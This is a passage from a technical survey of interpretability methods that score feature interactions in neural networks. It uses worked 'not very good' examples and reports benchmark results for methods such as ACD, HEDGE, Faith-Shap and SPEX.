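where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. This puts more weight on small sets. In the example, the interaction without "very" counts for two thirds and the one with "very" for one third, which gives −3.4.

**Faith-Shap.** Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the scores as a simplified model of the network. They choose a score E for each feature and each pair so that, for every set S of features, the scores of the features and pairs inside S add up to roughly F(S). Formally, they minimize

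Σ μ(S) × [F(S) − Σ E(R)]²

where the inner sum runs over the subsets R of S with at most two members. The weight is μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], and the fit must be exact for the empty set and for the complete input. The resulting pair scores are again averages of δᵢⱼF(T), with the most weight on sets of medium size.

| Method | "not" | "very" | "good" | "not" and "good" | "very" and "good" | "not" and "very" | Sum |
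|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −2.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −3.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −5.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −3.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −3.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

The differences are small here, but in other cases they can reverse the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues give an example with eleven people. A person alone earns nothing, but a team of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for each pair because people sometimes fail to cooperate. One would expect the interaction between two people to be about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives +0.1. Two people who start a team have an interaction of +1.9, because neither could earn anything alone. If they join one other person, their interaction is −1.1, and if they join a larger team, it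 is −0.1. The first case has a weight of 18% in the Shapley–Taylor index, 10% in the Shapley interaction index, and less than 5% in Faith-Shap.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer a different example, a function that outputs 1 if a majority of features are present and 0 otherwise. They see this as a pure case of interaction. With three features, their index gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which they consider a mistake. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and gives each single feature 1/3. Each side can therefore find a function on which its index looks more sensible. The choice of index depends on whether one cares more about what happens when few features are present or about approximating the network well over all sets of features.

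Both indices give plausible interactions in trained networks. In the review "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the Shapley–Taylor interaction from the negation equalled 78% of the total change in a convolutional network's output. In a BERT model that classified film reviews, Tsai and colleagues found that "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.82.

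Calculating Shapley-based interaction scores exactly for a review of n words takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, or 32,768 for 15 words. Tsai and colleagues needed fewer runs to estimate the pair scores for such reviews to a set accuracy: about 890 for Faith-Shap, 2,800 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. Calculating one CD interaction score takes three decompositions.

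### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. The integrated-gradients score of "good" is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to that score and measure how much "not" contributed to it. For two different features this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

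where x′ is the baseline and α and β are only variables of integration. The second derivatives form a matrix known as the Hessian, hence the name. The Shapley-based methods switch features on and off in different combinations, whereas this one moves all features together along the path from the baseline to the input.

Each feature also gets a main effect Γᵢᵢ, which is whatever remains of its integrated-gradients score after subtracting its interactions. All the entries together add up to F(x) − F(x′). But the main effects still contain some of the interaction. Suppose a network computes

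F = −0.5 × not + 2 × good − 3 × not × good

which matches the four logits at the start of this section. The interaction appears twice in the matrix, as −0.75 for "not" with "good" and −0.75 for "good" with "not", so the total is −1.5 instead of −3. The other half ends up in the main effects, which are −1.25 for "not" and 1.25 for "good" instead of −0.5 and 2. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, describe this as leakage and show that it also occurs when one applies Shapley values to themselves.

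Another difficulty is that the formula gives interaction scores of zero for ReLU networks, because they are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores. This does not require retraining, but the scores then explain a slightly different network.

The main example for Integrated Hessians is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98% confidence, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with almost the same confidence. Integrated Hessians gave a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the transformer, but mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as between "movie" and "bad". The method also gave positive interactions between negative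 adjectives describing the same noun, because the second adjective has less effect than it would alone. For example, if "bad" and "awful" each lower a logit by 2 and together lower it by 3, their interaction is +1.

### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object to showing readers a positive score for "bad" and "awful". Their method, Archipelago, separates two tasks that the other methods combine, using ArchDetect to find which features interact and ArchAttribute to score each group of interacting features.

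ArchDetect calculates δᵢⱼ twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them at the baseline, then averages the squares. For "not" and "good" in "not very good", that gives (4.2² + 3²)/2, or about 13.3. Squaring discards the sign, so the score measures only the strength of the interaction. ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs. If "not" interacts with "good" and "good" with "very", all three words form one group.

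ArchAttribute scores a group by its effect when everything else is at the baseline:

φ(group) = F(group present, rest at baseline) − F(baseline)

"Not good" therefore gets −1.5, and "bad" and "awful" together get −3. Each score is the value of the phrase on its own. It includes the separate effects of the words, so it is no longer an interaction in the sense used here.

This matters for Tsang and colleagues' comparison on BERT. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with human ratings of how positive phrases in SST were, using only the highest and lowest 10% of scores. ArchAttribute reached 0.84, the Shapley–Taylor index 0.29, Integrated Hessians 0.13 and the Shapley interaction index −0.02. But an interaction score does not measure how positive a phrase is, so the test supports the claim that ArchAttribute is easier to read without showing that the other methods measured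 the interactions badly.

Tsang and colleagues also fault CD for lacking completeness, since the scores of separate groups need not add up to the output. A survey, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), compares methods on six formal requirements and lists CD as meeting none. One requirement is that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical scores. CD does not guarantee this, because it follows the calculation inside the network. Following the calculation is a drawback if only the outputs matter, but it helps someone who wants to know how the network computes them.

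### Should a phrase's score depend on its neighbors?

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) raise a more specific objection to CD in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. Measuring what two phrases contribute together requires knowing what each contributes on its own, so they argue that a phrase's score should stay the same when the words around it change. They call this property context independence.

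The "not good" example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Each row below subtracts the scores of the two words from the score of the phrase, but scores the words differently:

| How the words are scored | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Phrase minus words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Shapley value | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion | −3.5 | −1 | −1.5 | +3 |

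Shapley values already include half of the interaction in each word's score, so nothing remains after the subtraction. Occlusion includes all of it in both scores, so the subtraction removes it twice and reverses the sign. (The sign alone cannot explain occlusion's weak result in the negation test, because two distributions that overlap around zero still overlap after a change of sign.)

CD scores also depend on the neighboring words, and Jin and colleagues identify the steps that cause this. In the original LSTM version, the cause is the averaging rule for nonlinear functions, because one of the two quantities it averages is what the phrase adds on top of γ, the part due to the other words. In the earlier tanh example, a term of 2 received 1.24 when the other term was −1. It would receive only 0.60 if the other term were +1.

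The later rules, which ACD uses, split the bias proportionally between β and γ, so γ affects the score. With Wβ = 3 and a bias of 2, the phrase gets 4.5 if Wγ is −1 and 4 if Wγ is −3.

Jin and colleagues address this by averaging the phrase's score over many possible surrounding words. They train a small language model on the same texts as the classifier and use it to replace the words around the phrase with plausible alternatives. They then calculate the phrase's score in two ways.

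**Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD)** keeps the structure of CD but changes the rule for nonlinear functions:

β′ = average of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)]

Here σ is the nonlinear function, h is its total input, and the average runs over the sampled sentences. With tanh and β = 2, if the sampled neighbors contribute −1, 0 and +1, the phrase gets 0.91 regardless of its neighbor in the actual review. SCD treats the multiplications in an LSTM the same way. In transformers, it does not decompose the softmax.

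**Sampling and occlusion (SOC)** does not use the inside of the network. It deletes the phrase from each sampled sentence and averages the change in output:

φ(p) = (1/K) Σₖ [F(xₖ) − F(xₖ without p)]

where p is the phrase and xₖ is the k-th of K sampled sentences. Suppose the language model replaces "not" with a neutral word nine times out of ten. Deleting "good" then lowers the logit by 2 in nine sentences and raises it by 1 in the tenth, so "good" scores 1.7, compared with −1 under ordinary occlusion.

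### Results on an LSTM and BERT

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM and on BERT, with 20 samples per phrase and ten replaced words. They used two measures, the correlation of word scores with the weights of a linear model and the correlation of phrase scores with human ratings. These are the results for SST:

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
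| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACD rules | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradSHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Sampling helped a little on the LSTM and a lot on BERT. The gap was even larger on TACRED, a dataset for identifying relationships such as whether two people are siblings, where the word correlation for BERT was 0.01 for CD and 0.80 for both SCD and SOC. These figures predate the transformer rules for CD that Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, so they do not apply to that version.

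Arras and colleagues' objection to the 2018 tests applies here too, since both standards ignore context. A method that averages over contexts should match such standards better even if it is no closer to what the network did with a particular review. GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with Shapley values, also did almost as well as SCD, even though it scores a phrase by adding up its words' scores and so cannot represent interactions. High correlations on this test are therefore weak evidence that a method handles interactions well.

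Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each one would make them trust the model. On SST with BERT, people ranked SOC above ACD and GradSHAP, and on TACRED with an LSTM, they ranked SCD above CD. These rankings don't measure faithfulness, since people can trust a clear explanation that is wrong.

A simpler way to remove context is to give the network only the phrase. This did reasonably well on the LSTM, with correlations of 0.68 for words and 0.56 for phrases. Jin and colleagues then trained another LSTM that was just as accurate on complete reviews but had learned reversed labels for isolated words. The method's correlations fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while those for SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A network's response to a fragment may therefore have little to do with how it uses the same words in a sentence. ArchAttribute could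 have the same problem, because it also presents a phrase in an otherwise blank input.

### The cost of ignoring context

Full context independence would give a phrase the same score in every sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the score a global explanation, which describes the network's average behavior rather than its behavior on one input. In practice, SCD and SOC replace only the words nearest the phrase and keep the rest of the sentence, so their scores still depend partly on context.

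In "The boys near the car greet", the plural "boys" determines the form of the verb. In "The car near the boys", a network that has learned the grammar should ignore "boys" when choosing the verb form. A context-independent score for "boys" would average the two cases, which can hide the network's ability to tell them apart. The interactions would then have to account for the difference, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and 1,140 groups of three.

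Context independence is useful for measuring an interaction because it keeps the effect of "not" out of the score for "good". It is less suitable as a requirement for every attribution. Someone who wants to know how "good" affected the prediction for this review needs a score that takes "not" into account.

A recent approach by Baniecki and colleagues reports both. It starts with a feature's ordinary score and calculates how much each other feature changed it. In the two-word example, the Shapley value of "good" is 0.5. It would be 2 without "not", so "not" changes it by −1.5. Likewise, the Shapley value of "not" is −2, with −0.5 from the word itself and −1.5 from "good". The two changes add up to the interaction of −3. The method works with any attribution that one can recalculate after masking part of the input, and the two changes can differ when the underlying scores come from gradients.

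Baniecki and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3, a language model from Google, using a version of LRP designed for transformers. In a prompt about a chest scan, "pulmonary" had more influence on the answer when "embolism" was also present, but removing "pulmonary" made "embolism" more important. They describe these results as a qualitative demonstration on a few prompts, and say that a proper comparison of methods would also need tests of faithfulness.

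## Arranging feature groups into a tree

CD and the interaction scores above measure a group of features that someone has already chosen. Choosing a group is difficult because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. A 20-word review has more than a million groups of words, and a 28 by 28 pixel image has about 10²³⁶ groups of pixels. Each CD score takes roughly one forward pass, so no one can compute them all, and the full list would be too long for a reader to use.

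Singh and colleagues developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to pick out a small number of feature groups worth showing. ACD starts from single features, uses CD scores to grow them into larger groups, and displays the result as a tree. Single words or pixels are at the bottom, the complete input is at the top, and every group in between has its own CD score.

### The ACD procedure

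1. Compute the CD score of every single feature and put the features in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the groups near the top of the queue and add them to the tree. A setting k, fixed at 95 for images and 90 for text, determines how near the top they must be.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent feature, in every possible way. In text this is the next word on either side, and in an image it is any pixel that touches the patch.
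4. Rank each extended group by its gain, CD(extended group) − CD(original group), and put it in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2. For text, stop once every word is in the tree. For images, stop after a set number of rounds and merge the remaining groups one at a time by the same ranking.

The 2018 paper defines k inconsistently. In the text, the algorithm selects groups whose scores are within k% of the highest, while in the pseudocode it uses a percentile. For large photographs, Singh and colleagues started from blocks of pixels instead of single pixels to save computing time.

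The phrase "not very good" shows how the steps work. Suppose the CD scores for "positive" equal the logits that the previous section used for this phrase:

| "not" | "very" | "good" | "not very" | "very good" | "not very good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.7 |

"Good" has the highest score, so it enters the tree first. Its only neighbor is "very", and extending it to "very good" gains 3 − 2 = 1. This gain is higher than the scores of "very" and "not", so ACD selects "very good" next. Adding "not" lowers the score from 3 to −1.7 and completes the tree. From bottom to top, the tree shows a positive word, a more positive phrase, and then a negative one.

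The tree depends on the class one wants to explain. If the scores for "negative" are the same numbers with opposite signs, ACD starts with "not", extends it to "not very" and then "not very good", and never forms "very good" as a separate group.

The gain in step 4 also differs from the interaction score in the previous section, because it subtracts the score of the original group but not that of the added feature. If "great" scores 2, "fun" scores 1.5, and "great fun" scores 3.5, the two words don't interact, but extending "great" to "great fun" still gains 1.5. Two words can therefore join early in the tree just because both have high scores. They interact only if the phrase's score differs from the sum of their individual scores.

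### Groups that ACD cannot find

ACD only forms contiguous groups. This keeps the search small, since a 20-word sentence has only 210 contiguous phrases, but it means ACD can't group distant words without including the words between them. In "The boys near the car greet", any group that contains "boys" and "greet" must also contain "near the car".

In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The important combination was "available" in one sentence and "has a" in the other. A tree of contiguous groups can't show this combination until it has joined almost the whole input. Ju and colleagues argue that the restriction suits transformers particularly badly, because attention relates all words to each other at once, however far apart they are.

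Their alternative merges whichever two groups interact most, wherever they are in the text. To measure the interaction, it removes each group in turn and records how much the other group's score changes. The researchers ran this method with and without the contiguity restriction, then blanked out the words that each version ranked highest. BERT's accuracy fell faster without the restriction on both SST and the sentence pairs. Since the two versions differed only in the restriction, this is good evidence that the restriction keeps the method from finding groups that matter to the model's predictions.

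Ju and colleagues also compared their method with ACD by removing the 10% or 20% of words that each method ranked highest. This lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 62.8 percentage points for their method, 52.5 for ordinary occlusion and 47.9 for ACD. This is weaker evidence against ACD, because such tests favor methods that resemble occlusion, as Ju and Zhang had pointed out a year earlier. Their method takes a lot of computation, because the number of scores it needs grows with the square of the number of words. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build such trees, criticizes it for this.

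ACD can also miss contiguous groups. It considers extending a group only after selecting it, so two neighboring words that each score close to zero stay low in the queue even if they have a strong effect together.

### Examples and a human study

In 2018, Singh and colleagues used ACD to examine an LSTM that classified 86.2% of SST reviews correctly. One negative review had been labeled positive. The tree reasonably gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The score became wrongly positive only when the two phrases were joined. Singh and colleagues concluded that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between them, but the total could also be positive because the praise outweighed the criticism. Without an interaction, the joined phrase's score would equal the sum of the two parts' scores.

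In the image example, VGG-16 classified a photograph as "puck." ACD found two separate patches that supported this label, one on the puck and one on the hockey player's skates. "Puck" scored clearly higher than the other likely classes only after ACD merged the two patches. Skates are a useful clue in ImageNet, where pucks tend to appear with hockey players, but they would be a spurious feature for a network that had to identify pucks in other settings.

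To test whether such trees help people, Singh and colleagues surveyed eleven graduate students who had taken a class in machine learning. The study covered SST, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It compared ACD with integrated gradients, occlusion, and CD scores without a tree.

In the first task, the students picked the more accurate of two networks. The researchers made the worse network by shuffling some of the better one's weights, which reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST, from 97.7% to 79.6% on MNIST, and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. Each question showed explanations of two predictions, one that only the first network got right and one that only the second got right, so the students couldn't just choose whichever network gave the correct answer. In the second task, the students ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust the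 better network's prediction.

| Dataset | Picking the better network | Ranking by trust |
|---|---|---|
| SST | ACD significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not CD | ACD significantly ahead of all three |
| MNIST | ACD similar to the others | ACD significantly ahead of occlusion only |
| ImageNet | Only ACD better than guessing, but its lead over the others not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15) | ACD significantly ahead of all three |

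The first task is more informative because it has a right answer. Its SST results don't show that the tree adds anything to the CD scores. The tree may have helped on ImageNet, but each method received only 33 answers per dataset, too few to be sure. In their 2021 review, Singh and colleagues repeat the ImageNet result without mentioning the p-values.

The trust rankings are statistically stronger, with p below 0.005 for every comparison on SST and ImageNet. However, the students ranked only correct predictions by the better network, so the rankings can't show whether ACD would make people suspicious of a bad prediction. ACD's image explanations also had an extra row of pictures showing the groups of pixels, and people may trust an explanation more when it contains more detail.

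### Stability under adversarial changes

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. Singh and colleagues tested how much ACD's trees change under five kinds of attack on MNIST. They ranked each image's pixels by the order in which the pixels joined the tree, then correlated the rankings for the original and altered images. Because each tree is specific to a class, the researchers averaged the results for the original prediction and the new one.

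The average correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 across 100 randomly chosen predictions per attack. Replacing the CD scores with occlusion scores in the same procedure lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.26. The stability therefore comes from the CD scores, not from the way ACD grows groups.

Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the trees capture fundamental features of an image and ignore noise. The result makes it unlikely that the trees are mostly noise, but a stable tree can still be unfaithful to the network. A program that ranked pixels by their distance from the nearest pen stroke would also produce similar rankings for both images, without using the network at all. The attacks changed the network's prediction, so its computation must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The scores in the tree might reflect it, but the test compared only the order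 in which pixels joined.

### Splitting from the top down

HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, builds the tree from the top down. It splits the full text where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, then repeatedly splits at the weakest point in any of the resulting pieces until only single words are left.

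HEDGE measures interactions with the Shapley interaction index described in the previous section, treating each piece of text as one feature. To limit computation, it uses only two neighboring pieces as context. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any classifier.

HEDGE can divide "not very good" in two places. With the logits above, the interaction between "not" and "very good" is −1.7 + 0.5 − 3 = −4.2, and between "not very" and "good" it is −1.7 + 0.5 − 2 = −3.2. The second is weaker, so HEDGE splits off "good" and keeps "not very" together. ACD, explaining the class "positive", joined "very" to "good" instead. The same numbers can therefore produce different trees, depending partly on the rule used to build them.

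Chen and colleagues found that, with their interaction scores, merging from the bottom up worked worse than splitting from the top down. For the review "a waste of good performance", the top-down tree included the phrase "waste of good", while the bottom-up tree didn't combine "waste" and "good" until the last step. They suggest that errors are larger at the bottom, where there are more pieces, and that early mistakes affect every later merge. This seems plausible, but their only evidence is this one example.

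The HEDGE paper also compares HEDGE with ACD on an LSTM. The test scatters the words of each method's highest-scoring phrase at random through the sentence and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It fell by 2.0 percentage points for HEDGE and 1.5 for ACD on SST, and by 5.0 and 3.8 on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. These differences are small. For BERT, HEDGE's phrases gave drops of 12.4 points on SST and 10.3 on IMDB, which suggests that BERT relied much more on word order than the LSTM did.

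In another test, nine people read reviews along with each method's top phrase, which had at most five words, and guessed from each phrase what the LSTM had predicted. They were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 82% with occlusion and 68% with ACD. As in the earlier comparisons with human labels, a faithful explanation can score poorly on this test if the network relies on an odd clue. This may have happened with BERT, which was a more accurate classifier than the LSTM, but whose predictions people guessed correctly only 75% of the time with HEDGE.

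HEDGE was useful for comparing two networks on the same review. BERT correctly classified the review as positive, and its tree separated out the phrase "not a bad" at the first step. The LSTM misclassified it, and in its tree "bad" was negative and "not" did not reverse it. Like ACD, though, HEDGE can only form contiguous phrases.

### Shapley values on a fixed tree

ACD and HEDGE both derive the tree from the network's behavior. Another approach starts with a tree and uses it to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. The widely used SHAP package does this in its Partition Explainer, which computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values for features that belong to groups.

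In a tree where every group divides into two branches, T₁ and T₂, the Owen value of a feature i in T₁ is

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

where Q is the set of features already present. The formula averages the feature's value with the other branch present and with it absent, then does the same one level down. At the bottom, the value is simply the change in output when the feature joins Q.

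Suppose the tree groups "very" with "good" and leaves "not" separate. "Good" then has four possible contexts. It adds 2 by itself and 3 after "very", and it lowers the logit by 1 after "not" and by 1.2 after "not very". The average is 0.7. The other rows below show how the scores change with a different tree or with none:

| Tree | "not" | "very" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Shapley values) | −2.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.7 |
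| "not" and "very good" | −2.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| "not very" and "good" | −2.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.7 |

The scores inside a group always add up to the group's Shapley value. In the second row, for example, "very good" gets 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 as a phrase. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to explain predictions at two levels of detail. CD's score for a phrase can differ from the sum of its words' scores, and this difference reveals interactions. A tree of Owen values keeps the scores consistent but hides those interactions.

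For a balanced tree, the number of network runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would still need about 2.5 billion runs. In practice, the software sets a fixed limit on runs and subdivides only the parts with the highest scores.

This makes the choice of tree important, and two papers from February 2026 try to improve it for images. SHAP normally cuts a picture in half along its longer side, then halves the pieces, regardless of what the picture shows. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) instead merges neighboring pixels of similar color into larger and larger regions, so that the branches tend to follow the outlines of objects, and then computes Owen values on that tree. In tests on several networks, including vision transformers, its regions matched the outlines of the labeled objects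 better than SHAP's rectangles did. Twenty people also ranked the heatmaps by helpfulness, and placed ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and SHAP's rectangles first in 6%.

These tests can penalize a faithful heatmap, as the hockey photograph illustrates. If a network recognizes pucks partly by the skates, the heatmap should highlight the skates, and it will match the puck's outline less well. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not use the labeled object, but argue that this affects all methods equally. However, a method whose regions follow object outlines has an advantage because the tests measure overlap with those outlines. Rashid and colleagues also ran tests that add or remove pixels and record the network's output. These tests don't depend on labeled outlines, and their method did well on them too.

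*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that Owen values can be misleading if the small regions don't fit consistently inside the large ones. Its method finds the large regions by detecting edges, then forms smaller ones with weights that take attributions into account. The paper describes ACD as difficult to apply to images, although Singh and colleagues had applied it to both MNIST and ImageNet. The paper also criticizes ACD for depending on the network's architecture, which is fair because CD needs a rule for every type of layer.

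### Trees for graph networks

Graph neural networks process data made of connected nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. At each layer, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbors. *DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts CD and ACD to these networks. The combination at each layer is a weighted sum, so it divides easily into a relevant and an irrelevant part. For biases and ReLUs, *DEGREE* uses the same rules as ACD.

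Their procedure for growing groups differs from ACD's in two ways. First, it averages how much a group adds to randomly sampled sets of nearby nodes. This resembles the averaging over surrounding words that Jin and colleagues introduced for text. Second, it ranks each possible extension by how far its effect is from the average, in either direction, and keeps those that reach at least 60% of the largest difference. An extension that sharply lowers the score can therefore enter the tree early, whereas ACD's pseudocode ranks by signed gain and would put it last.

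The nodes in a group still have to be connected, but they need not be next to each other in the text. One of the datasets represents reviews as graphs whose edges link grammatically related words, so "boys" and "greet" could be neighbors in such a graph.

Feng and colleagues tested the scores on artificial graphs in which the label depended on a small planted shape, such as a five-node "house". The correct answer is therefore known, provided the trained network uses the shape. They measured how well each method ranked the shape's nodes above the others, where 1 is a perfect score. Their method scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a standard graph network. It beat the best competing method on three of the four datasets and nearly matched it on the fourth. On real molecules, where the task was to predict which ones cause mutations, it scored 0.88, against 0.84 for the best competing method. These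 experiments tested the scores of individual nodes and edges, not the tree.

The evidence for the tree consists of examples. In one molecule, a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) counted moderately in favor of "mutagenic", and a carbon ring counted against it. Together, they counted strongly in favor, which agrees with what chemists know about such compounds. In another molecule, which the network misclassified as non-mutagenic, the tree correctly identified an amino group and part of a ring as signs of mutagenicity, but a methyl group elsewhere outweighed them. Feng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a negative interaction that the network wrongly learned.

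## Finding interactions in large language models

ACD and HEDGE only group neighboring words, a serious limitation for long prompts. ACD also needs the network's internal activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep private. In 2025, Yu and her colleagues at Berkeley published two methods that avoid both problems. The methods mask different parts of the input, replacing them with something uninformative, and use the changes in the output to identify the few large interactions.

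### The Fourier transform over masks

An input with n features has 2ⁿ possible masks, because each feature is either present or masked. Let f(S) be the model's output when it sees only the features in S. The Fourier transform turns these 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ coefficients, one for every set T of features:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

The sum runs over every S. The output f(S) has a plus sign if S contains an even number of the features in T, and a minus sign if it contains an odd number. The reverse formula, f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), recovers the outputs from the coefficients.

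In the "not good" example, the logits were 0 for neither word, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for both. In that order, the calculation is:

| Set T | Calculation | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0 − 0.5 + 2 − 1.5) / 4 | 0 |
| "not" | (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1.5) / 4 | 1 |
| "good" | (0 − 0.5 − 2 + 1.5) / 4 | −0.25 |
| "not" and "good" | (0 + 0.5 − 2 − 1.5) / 4 | −0.75 |

The coefficient for the empty set is the average output. Multiplying a single word's coefficient by −2 gives the average effect of adding that word, which is −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives their interaction, −3. With more words, the same multiplications give Banzhaf values and Banzhaf interactions, which resemble their Shapley counterparts but weight every set of other features equally.

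"Not very good" has eight coefficients. With the logits used earlier, the largest are 1.15 for "not", −0.9 for "not" and "good", and −0.35 for "good", while none of the others exceeds 0.15 in size. A simplified model f̂ that keeps only the average and these three coefficients predicts the eight outputs almost perfectly. The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ [f(S) − f̂(S)]² / Σ [f(S) − average]²

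which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Here it is 0.97. The best model without interactions reaches only 0.63. Both Berkeley papers use R² over random masks as their measure of faithfulness.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

An input of a thousand words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, too many to calculate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the assumptions that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that the large ones usually involve few features, mostly fewer than five.

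SPEX (Spectral Explainer) starts with 256 masks, chosen so that the Fourier transform of the model's outputs on the masked inputs gives 256 sums of coefficients. Each coefficient belongs to exactly one sum, effectively at random. If only about a hundred coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.

To identify which one, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with some inputs switched, so that masks that kept those inputs now hide them and vice versa. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched inputs, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose a sum consists almost entirely of the −0.9 for "not" and "good". Switching either "not" or "good" alone changes the sum to 0.9, while switching "very" leaves it at −0.9, so the set must be "not" and "good".

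Switching one input at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 inputs. SPEX needs only 55 repetitions because it switches many inputs at once, in patterns from an error-correcting code like those used in digital communications. The small coefficients in a sum can make some signs wrong, but the decoder still finds T if there aren't too many errors. SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums, which may isolate more coefficients, and repeats the process.

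The full procedure uses three sets of 256 masks, so an input of 1,000 words takes about 43,000 queries. An input of 12 to 36 words takes about 21,500. For 12 words, this saves nothing over trying every possible mask, since there are only 4,096.

### Tests of SPEX

Kang and colleagues used three tasks. In one, DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words. In the other two, HotpotQA and DROP, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, answered questions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require adding, counting or sorting facts in a paragraph. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other tasks. For the question-answering tasks, f(S) measured how probable the model's original answer remained when the input contained only part of the text.

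The table gives R² over 10,000 random masks per example. The scores without interactions are the better of Banzhaf values and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs. Faith-Banzhaf is a version of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally. It must consider every interaction up to a chosen size, so it is feasible only for short inputs.

| Task and length | SPEX | Without interactions | Faith-Banzhaf |
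|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | not feasible |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

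On short inputs, SPEX is about as faithful as Faith-Banzhaf. Unlike Faith-Banzhaf, it still works on long inputs, although its lead over methods without interactions is smaller there. SHAP scored far below zero on long reviews, partly because its attributions divide up the output for the complete input and aren't designed to predict outputs when the input is randomly masked.

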